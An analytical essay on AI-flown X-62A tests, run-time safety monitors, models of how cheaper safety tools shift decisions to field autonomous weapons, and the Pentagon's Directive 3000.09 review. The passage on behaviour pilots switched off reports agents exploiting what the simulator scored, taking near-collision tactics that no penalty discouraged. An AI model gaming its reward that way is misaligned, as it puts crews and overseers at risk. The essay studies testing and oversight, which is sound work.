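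### From simulation to a crewed opponent

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) in 2019, with dogfighting as the test problem. A dogfight is air combat at close range, where the pilots can see each other. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight.

The first AI-controlled flights of the X-62A took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 test flights, shared between ACE and its own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents practised dogfighting against computer-generated opponents, while AACO's fought a simulated enemy at long range. Engineers could switch between the two programs' software in minutes, so pilots sometimes finished tests for both within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations supplied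 ACE's agents and that the weapons were simulated too.

ACE flew 21 test flights, which DefenseScoop (2024) dates from December 2022 to September 2023, so the total includes ACE's share of the December flights. According to Kohler, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. That pace seems unusual given GE's estimate that recertifying modest code changes can take a year, although permission to fly an experiment is much easier to get than certification for service.

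Kohler does not separate the AI pilots from the software around them, so the 100,000 changed lines were not necessarily all in the pilots themselves. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. Some of the rapidly changing code was therefore probably safety code, in addition to the old trips.

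In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes them as the first in the air between an AI-flown and a human-flown F-16. Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the aircraft approaching nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

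Officials refused to say how often the AI won, citing national security. The flights therefore provide public evidence about flight safety and the pace of testing, but almost none about whether the agents could win a fight.

### How much time the safety trips saved

After the December 2022 flights, an unnamed AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the design of the safety trips was key to speeding up the tests. The AACO team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

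Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, described a much larger saving, saying that the upgraded aircraft had brought full-scale flight tests forward by at least a year. According to DARPA, the program saved that time because the X-62A let it skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft.

The program could skip the smaller aircraft because it had a full-sized jet that could carry a safety pilot, accept new software quickly and imitate the handling of other aircraft. The safety trips helped make this acceptable, but the year should not be credited to them alone. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them, and there was no comparison program, such as a similar jet flying similar agents under ordinary safety reviews. The officials who praised the aircraft were also running or using it.

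Even so, the AACO official's claim is more convincing than the promises about hazard databases, because it describes an observed event, the same-day flight of a revised agent, and the mechanism is easy to follow. If a safety board needed ten working days to examine each new agent, twenty versions would spend 200 working days in review. A monitor that the school already trusted would remove most of that wait.

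But the pause between versions was only part of the schedule. ACE made 21 flights over about ten months, or about two a month, so it can't have been flying a new agent every few hours throughout. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes assessing autonomy in high-performance aircraft as slow. It also argues that the X-62A takes too much time and money to meet the needs of a plan for more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. A single test aircraft can become the next bottleneck once the safety review no longer causes the delay.

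### Behaviour that pilots switched off

Agents that did well in simulation did not always do well in the air. When DARPA put its dogfighting program into a real aircraft, many of the new behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation led test pilots to shut off the AI and end the test, according to Josh Wallin, author of a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported his remarks, which he made at the study's launch.

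The official accounts are more positive. Hefron said after the first flights that the team had found some differences from simulation but no major problems. Kohler reports that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. These statements can all be true, since Kohler's covers only the dogfights and Wallin seems to have been describing earlier tests. Before September 2023, the developers may have removed the behaviours that alarmed the pilots. None of these accounts gives the number of times a pilot switched off an agent, so it is impossible to tell how much flying time was lost to the problem.

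A simulator rewards an agent for whatever its designers chose to score. If they score only victory, the agent may learn to point the aircraft at an opponent and turn away at the last moment, because the simulator doesn't penalize near misses. A pilot in the aircraft who expects a collision will stop the maneuver, which may prevent a crash or may interrupt a sound tactic that no human would have tried. Either way, the test ends and the engineers have to work out whether the pilot was right.

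The pilots probably also objected to some behaviour that the 200 limits allowed. The trips would have intervened automatically if an agent had been about to break a limit, so a pilot who acted first was applying a stricter standard. The trips made it quick to fly the next version, but developers needed more versions because the agents had learned behaviour in the simulator that pilots would not tolerate. Assurance constrained development here on a small scale, because a person with the authority to stop an unready system did so and the developers had to respond.

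Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) argues that tactics a machine learns for itself may improve its performance but make people less willing to adopt it later. It therefore recommends that operators work with developers early and that developers make the agents' behaviour easier to explain. It also recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools and revise its test-safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a crash with no crew aboard puts fewer lives at risk. Revising those policies could speed up testing without any new tool.

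The Test Pilot School has since worked on measuring the gap between simulation and flight. In a project called Have Remy, its students helped design and test agents that evade missiles. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, announced the flights on 23 February 2026, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. The students shaped the agents' training in hours, using billions of missions in the company's simulation engine, and guided their development with a detailed F-16 simulator before the live flights. They also gave feedback on new algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, as The Aviationist (2026) reports. A warning that an agent is flying differently from how it flew in simulation would be useful even if the agent had broken no limit. The published accounts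 don't cover how well the algorithms worked.

### A gentler monitor

Safety trips also have a cost in test time, because each one ends the agent's control. If the limits are very cautious, they may do so during exactly the hard manoeuvres that the engineers want to study. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a monitor that takes over gradually. It mixes two commands:

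actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ depends on *h*, the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began immediately:

λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>, for *h* ≥ 0

The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. When β*h* is 3, the backup contributes 5% of the command. At 0.5 it contributes 61%, and when no margin is left it has full control. In these flights the backup was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

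The team flew 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the monitor kept the aircraft between those altitudes. In another, the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet took a moment to respond to the corrected command. The team counted all 14 as successes.

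The flights show that a monitor can protect a fast jet without stopping the test. They are weaker evidence about AI pilots, because a person was flying. A neural network might issue a combination of commands that no human would attempt. In theory, the method handles such commands if its model of the aircraft is accurate enough, but that model ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

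### Live sensors in 2026

Until recently, the agents relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026 replaced some of it with data from a real infrared sensor, which detects other aircraft by their heat. The sensor tracked a T-38 jet trainer and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

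This partly addresses the criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested settings and uncooperative opponents. But a trainer sent up for the test is very different from an enemy using decoys. The 27 intercepts also don't establish a low failure rate. Even if no attempts failed and each was independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 10.5%.

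Lockheed Martin says that fitting the agents to the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that all the ground testing for HAVE HEAT and a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, also took three months. So a revised agent may fly again within hours, but connecting new equipment took months. Lockheed Martin credits the speed to its own software for generating agents, while the Air Force credits the aircraft's modular design and the combined team, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. In explaining the speed, neither gives the safety trips the role that the AACO official gave them in 2022.

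HAVE HOLIDAYS was more relevant to safety. It put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The next upgrades will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports. The Air Force plans to use them to test several sensors, combat systems and agents working together. In those tests, a monitor that keeps one aircraft from crashing will address a smaller part of the safety problem.

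### From flight limits to targets

A run-time monitor needs a quantity it can measure reliably, a limit for that quantity, and a safe action to fall back on. Flight provides all three, but choosing a target does not, as some hypothetical cases illustrate.

| Hazard | What the monitor must measure | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft hits the ground | Height, speed and attitude | A minimum height | Level the wings and climb |
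| The weapon fires outside its permitted zone | Its own position and the aim point | The edge of the zone | Hold fire |
| The weapon attacks a civilian | Who the person is and what they are doing | No simple numerical limit | Hold fire |

The second case is feasible if the position data are good. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar step for cars. Earlier monitors focused on collisions and road boundaries. The new one also checks whether a high-level command would keep the vehicle out of restricted areas and let it finish its mission.

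In the third case, the monitor would need its own way of recognising civilians. An infrared sensor can detect a person, but body heat doesn't show whether a soldier is fighting or has surrendered. The monitor could run a second recognition program and block the shot if the two programs disagreed. That might prevent some mistakes, but the monitor would no longer be much simpler than the controller, so it would be as hard to verify. Engineers would also have to check it again whenever the enemy changed clothes or tactics. The X-62A's monitor saved time because it had stayed the same since the 1990s.

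An uncrewed weapon also has no safety pilot to take over and land it when the safety layer trips, as the X-62A does. Automation can perform a short rescue, as the system that saved the student in 2016 did, but a person was aboard to fly home afterwards. Designers of an uncrewed weapon would have to automate everything that follows the trip, including the decision whether to continue the mission, return or crash somewhere harmless. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's version of Kohler's announcement, the laboratory's Chris Ristich described the X-62A as a way to explore new AI behaviour quickly, with flights by uncrewed systems for final validation. Reflying an agent within hours belongs to the exploratory stage.

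A fixed monitor could still be useful after fielding. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the CNAS launch that updates to military AI may arrive within hours or days. He suggested that in a war, qualified people in combat units might have to test them. They could rely on a monitor to keep an updated drone from crashing into friendly aircraft, and spend their limited time testing whether it still recognises the right targets. Shanahan also warned that fear of losing to China could lead the Pentagon to cut testing short, leaving troops to discover faults in battle.

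Faster development had not solved the problem of certification when ACE made its announcement in April 2024. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reports. To field one, a service would have had to create that route or grant an exception, and an armed aircraft that chose its own targets would also have needed approval under Directive 3000.09. If those steps determined the fielding date, a new agent every few hours would have improved the weapon without getting it fielded sooner.

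## A model of what cheaper safety does to the decision to field

Safety tools can affect whether a weapon enters service, as well as when. A military that considers a weapon too dangerous to use may decide to field it once a tool makes it safer. This can increase total harm from accidents, and a small model with invented numbers shows when it does.

### One owner and one weapon

A weapon is worth 10 units to its owner, and the owner would lose 60 in an accident. Engineers put the chance of an accident during the weapon's service at 20%. The expected loss is 20% of 60, or 12, which is more than the weapon is worth, so the owner keeps it out of service. A new tool then cuts the chance to 10% and the expected loss to 6. The owner fields the weapon, and the expected harm from accidents rises from 0 to 6. The decision is still sensible, since the owner gains 10 and expects to lose 6.

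A tool that only makes safety cheaper can have the same effect. If engineers already knew how to cut the chance to 10% but the work cost 5 units, the work and the remaining risk would together cost 11, and the owner would not field the weapon. If the tool cuts the cost of the work to 2, the total falls to 8 and the owner fields it.

If a war raises the weapon's value to 15, the owner would field it even at a 20% chance of an accident. The tool therefore halves the expected harm, from 12 to 6.

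The tool could also make the weapon look safer without making it safer. Suppose the estimate falls to 10% while the true chance stays at 20%. An owner who values the weapon at 10 now fields it, expected harm rises from 0 to 12, and the owner loses 2 units on average. An unrealistic simulator could produce such an estimate without anyone lying.

What separates these cases is a threshold. The owner fields the weapon when:

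estimated chance of an accident < value of the weapon / cost of an accident

With a value of 10 and a loss of 60, the threshold is about 16.7%. Let *L* be the loss from an accident, and let *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> be the true chances of an accident before and after the tool.

| Estimate without the tool | Estimate with the tool | What the owner does | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
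| Above the threshold | Below it | Fields the weapon because of the tool | Rises by *p*<sub>1</sub>*L* |
| Below | Below | Fields it either way | Falls by (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*L* |
| Above | Above | Keeps it out either way | None |
| Below | Above | Keeps it out because of the tool | Falls by *p*<sub>0</sub>*L* |

When the owner decides to field a weapon because of the tool, the owner gains if the true chance of an accident is below the threshold and loses if it is not. The last row illustrates the constraint argument. If hazard analysis shows that a weapon's chance of an accident is 20%, not the estimated 10%, the owner withdraws it and expected harm falls from 12 to 0.

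Modest safety improvements can increase expected harm the most. Cutting the chance from 20% to 16% raises expected harm from 0 to 9.6, while cutting it to 1% raises expected harm to only 0.6.

In the model, safety tools can also speed up fielding without saving any testing time. If ordinary engineering lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points a year, a weapon that starts at 20% reaches the threshold after 20 months. A tool that cuts the chance to 10% today brings fielding forward by 20 months.

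All this assumes that an unfielded weapon causes no harm, which is wrong if troops use something worse in the meantime. The article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that testers should compare such weapons with the available alternatives, including humans. If the crewed weapon being replaced has an expected accident loss of 8, fielding the new one reduces that loss to 6.

### Risk compensation

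Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risk smaller, as when a driver goes faster because the car has seat belts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises two explanations. Wilde (1982) proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Peltzman (1975) explained the effect as rational economic behaviour, which is how the owner in the model behaves.

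Hedlund's review (2000) found risk compensation in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. A military deciding whether to field a weapon probably meets all four conditions, since its officials read the safety reports, want the weapon and make the decision. But almost all the research concerns personal injury and health, so applying it to weapons relies on theory.

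### Races in which someone always builds the technology

A rival changes the calculation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, and said that the model could apply to other races with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
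2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

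The authors calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the reasoning is short. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety if these are equal, which gives:

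*s* = Δ / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

With μ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
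| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. They are also more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

The model has no parameter for how much safety slows a team, but one is easy to add. If each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units, the team with the highest *c* − *ks* wins, which is also the team with the highest *c*/*k* − *s*. Halving *k* therefore has the same effect as doubling μ, which lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. For two teams with an enmity of 1 who know each other's capabilities, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

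Cheaper safety helps in this race because somebody always builds the technology. No team can decide the risk is too great and stay out, so the race resembles the case of the wartime weapon that its owner would have fielded anyway.

The model also assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. In their version:

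chance that the state ahead wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

A state's lead is the amount by which its capability minus safety exceeds its rival's, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, and 88% when *m* is 20. States usually give up more safety in decisive races, because the same cut in safety raises their chance of winning by more. Openness about capabilities makes decisive races more dangerous but less decisive ones safer, because a state that can see it is far from its rival competes less.

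Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states developing a next-generation fighter or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because losing would be only slightly worse than winning. An armed ground robot is more like a new tank than the first atomic bomb. So the pressure to cut corners is probably weaker for most autonomous weapons than the models of a race for transformative AI imply.

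### Races in which a state can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a race in which states can hold a technology back. Two states slowly gain technical knowledge, which has three levels. In each period a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

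In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait until it catches up.
- Above about 20%, both can wait, and if they draw level they deploy the weaker version.

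In the model, the states settle on the safest behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. If a safety tool then cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, and the draft's other numbers are used, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. It rises because the tool makes the most dangerous version just safe enough to use.

The draft uses fully autonomous weapons as one of its examples. It says major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial advances in safety may persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remain. This is the acceleration argument, presented as a warning, but the claim that major powers have held back overlooks automatic guns such as the Phalanx.

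*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, presents a related but less pessimistic model. Modeling Cooperation explains the results in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A safety breakthrough lets developers build the same system with less risk, or a more powerful system with the same risk. Competition pushes them towards the more powerful system and can use up the whole gain in safety. But if they are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive, they can't trade the gain away, and the breakthrough reduces risk.

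Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would leave total risk higher than before, because this model produces that result only under restrictive assumptions. That is a good reason to doubt the result when developers can raise performance gradually, but a weaker one when a military either fields a weapon or leaves it in storage, because the decision to field it raises expected harm abruptly.

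Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a compatible result for two companies that share a risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk rules one out.

### When to share a safety tool

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival lowers total risk most reliably when the rival would field the weapon anyway. In the one-owner model, a rival that values its weapon at 15 halves its expected harm when it receives the tool, while one that values its weapon at 10 starts to field the weapon. Enmity never makes a race safer in Stafford and colleagues' model, but it does make safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already taking the risk.

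Risk compensation is most likely to cancel the safety gain when the recipient has been holding back out of caution and the gain is small. Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share some results until the research can reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest that researchers might do more good by making a less powerful weapon safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one.

Both suggestions are hard to follow. A researcher would have to know how close a foreign government is to its threshold, and governments keep that secret. Sharing can also make the rival stronger. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* discusses sharing methods for limiting where a weapon operates without supervision and for shutting it down safely. The article acknowledges that an adversary could use these methods to field more reliable weapons against the state that shared them, and says each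 state must weigh this against the danger of facing unreliable weapons.

### The argument from rivals

Supporters of fast fielding often reply that one side's delay does not stop a rival. If the rival fields its weapon anyway, the side that waits gives up an advantage without preventing anything.

The one-owner model can include this by adding *r*, the harm to the owner of being without the weapon when the rival has one. The owner then fields its weapon when the expected loss is less than 10 + *r*. At a 20% chance of an accident, the expected loss is 12, so *r* has to be more than 2. If *r* is 1, the owner should wait even though the rival won't. In a war, *r* may well be large enough to justify fielding the weapon. But anyone making this argument has to show how large *r* is, because a rival's drone does not make an army's own drone any less likely to shoot that army's soldiers.

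*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. It finds that the prospect of coming second can make rivals deploy early, however large the catastrophe would be. But in that model the catastrophe harms every player. When a robot fires on friendly troops, its owner bears most of the loss, so a larger loss is still a reason to wait.

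Rivalry can still be harmful when each state suffers only from its own accidents. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold in that case, although a state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to prevent the other's disaster. They mention the American military's rapid change of aircraft during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on home soil killed more than 15,000 people.

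The argument also assumes that the rival really is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this as one of four assumptions behind the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence. Governments have been badly wrong about this before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

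If one side rushes, its rival may rush too. Rivals can't see whether a weapon uses AI, because that depends on its software. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that a state facing this uncertainty may feel threatened and rush its own weapons into service without proper testing. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The game was simplified, so the result is only suggestive for defence ministries, but it counts against treating a rival's behaviour as fixed.

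A leader may even be able to bargain with a state that is behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the other state agrees not to pursue the dangerous kind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exchanged civilian nuclear technology for restraint on nuclear weapons. The deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when being first is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

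Finally, the race models can exaggerate how much harm an early start prevents. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful team that wins removes the danger from a careless one. But two armies can both field autonomous weapons, and the harm from their accidents adds up. If each side's expected harm is 12, the total is 24, whichever side fielded them first. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, both states invested less in safety at high levels of enmity, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

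### Harm that the owner does not count

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker with a reliable estimate of the risk. In practice, a program manager whose career depends on the weapon may value fielding it more than the army does. The risk estimate may also come from a few trials in unrealistic conditions.

These models also leave out people who belong to neither side. In *Racing to the Precipice*, everyone who suffers from a disaster is a competitor who takes it into account. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and find that a careful state takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful. But each state in their model still counts only its own loss.

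Suppose an accident would do 60 units of harm to the owner and another 60 to civilians. At a 10% chance of an accident, the owner expects to lose 6 and fields the weapon, which is worth 10 to it, for an expected gain of 4. Civilians also expect to lose 6, so the total expected loss is 12, which exceeds the weapon's value by 2. If the owner counted harm to civilians as well as to itself, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%. A safety tool that lowers the risk from above 16.7% to between those two figures therefore leads the owner to field a weapon that is expected to do more harm than good, even though the tool works and the risk estimate is correct.

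An owner who ignores civilian deaths will also undervalue an autonomous weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the artillery it replaces, and may field it too late. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse a weapon could stop a dangerous one but couldn't make a military field a safer one.

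## Directive 3000.09: the US review that makes assurance a condition of fielding

In the United States, senior Pentagon officials outside a weapon's program can reject the weapon, although they work for the department that will use it. Their power comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012.

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the department mistakenly believe that the directive bans certain kinds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contradicts several news reports that make the same claim.

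### Human judgement and realistic tests

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the term flexible and said the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement doesn't have to mean that a person controls each shot. For example, an officer might study a valley, conclude that it holds enemy tanks and no civilians, and release a drone to attack the tanks it finds there. That could count as enough judgement even though nobody chose a particular tank.

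Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticised both versions of the directive for leaving the appropriate level of human judgment unclear. This ambiguity also makes assurance harder. Engineers can test whether an operator notices a warning within five seconds, but only after someone has decided that the weapon's operator needs to notice it.

The testing rules are more concrete. Programs must verify and validate the hardware and software, then put the weapon through realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that:

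- the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it;
- it completes an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else breaks off or gets further instructions from its operator;
- it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

These rules apply whichever purchasing route a program takes. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

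The directive does not put a number on "sufficient". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the text does not state them. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. Never firing would remove all risk but fail the mission, so officials have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Programs might offer them anything from 50 successful trials to the 3,000 in the earlier calculation.

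### Approvals, exemptions and waivers

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve any non-exempt fully autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

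Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programs, and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding includes sending a prototype to war, but not using one in tests, exercises or experiments. A service can build and fly an early prototype without the senior review, as long as the prototype stays out of combat.

The directive excludes some technology, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said other policies already governed cyber systems.

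Four further groups of weapons must meet the testing rules but do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment;
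- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by stopping a truck's engine with microwaves.

"Supervised" here means that an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A Phalanx gun firing at incoming missiles from a crewed warship fits the second group. A program that relies on an exemption must document it before formal development and again before fielding.

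Under the exemptions, developers can avoid the senior review by letting the operator choose the target. A drone sent after a particular formation of tanks that an officer has selected is semi-autonomous, but one sent to find any tank of a certain model is fully autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class and not a "specific target group". A drone that can do both needs the review. The directive's text requires the review for semi-autonomous weapons only if they also have a fully autonomous mode, though the Congressional Research Service writes more generally that the review covers some semi-autonomous weapons.

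In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver covers the two senior approvals and the list of points officials must check for each. The testing rules, the requirement for human judgement and the separate duty to carry out a legal review still apply, but senior officials outside the program no longer have to verify that anyone has done the tests. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

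### One drone through both reviews

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over 100 square kilometres, picks out enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. The enemy jams the drone's radio, so nobody can approve each attack. The drone is lethal, chooses its own targets and isn't defending anything, so none of the exemptions applies.

The first review takes place while the drone is still mostly a design. The officials must verify seven points, and reusable tools help much more with some than with others.

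| What the officials verify | What a reusable tool could supply | What the program must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| The design leaves room for appropriate human judgement | A control screen that worked on an earlier drone | How much judgement this mission needs |
| The drone attacks only within the intended time and area | A boundary monitor and simulations | That the monitor works with this drone's navigation under jamming |
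| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Hazard lists from older weapons | Whether the drone can tell a tank from a combine harvester |
| Safety and security features keep failures rare and limited | Linked hazard records and code analysis | New risk ratings and proof that the safeguards fit |
| Test plans are realistic and strict enough | Standard plans and scoring software | How strict the tests should be, given what a mistake would do |
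| Plans are in place to follow the department's AI principles | Checklists and record-keeping | Who will do the work, and with what staff |
| Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Organised technical records | The legal opinion |

The second row restricts the design, because a drone that cannot complete an attack within its limits has to break off or get new instructions. This drone has no radio link, so it can only break off, and its developers need an automatic fallback, such as flying to an empty field and landing. Reusing a verified monitor from another program could save them months if it suits the new drone.

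By the second review, the officials need evidence that these plans worked. They must verify that testers have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that trained operators understand its controls and limitations. The program also needs a way to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use after fielding.

The review also requires developers to have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, a task especially well suited to reusable tools. Suppose that in trials the drone dives at combine harvesters in low evening light. The developers retrain its recognition software and run the new version overnight on thousands of stored pictures. Automated tests then check that the boundary monitor still works. With a test system already in place, this work could take a few days instead of several weeks.

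The directive encourages this kind of tool. When a program changes a weapon's software after its first operational tests, testers must use automated methods such as simulation "whenever feasible" to check that critical safety features still work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must also coordinate with the two main testing offices on common tools for AI in weapons. The Pentagon therefore already expects better tools to help programs meet its conditions for fielding.

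Safety tools can't produce the final legal review. A database can show how many times a drone mistook a harvester for a tank, and in what conditions, but lawyers must judge whether the Army may lawfully use that drone in a farming district at harvest time. Good records might shorten the lawyers' reading time, but they might also reveal a problem that takes longer to resolve.

Evidence about how people use a system is also hard to reuse. A control screen that rested soldiers understood in an earlier program may confuse tired soldiers who have to release ten drones at once. The new program would need trials with its own operators.

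If the Army later wants the drone to attack radar trucks, or to work in a city instead of open country, it may need both reviews again. A variant requires new approval when changes to its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures put it substantially outside the old approval. Tools that retest the unchanged parts would save time with each variant. Programs also have a reason to seek broad approval at the start, though it takes more evidence to justify.

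The directive sets no deadline for the approving officials. If they take three months to read the file on a drone, a tool that prepares the file a month sooner does not shorten their review.

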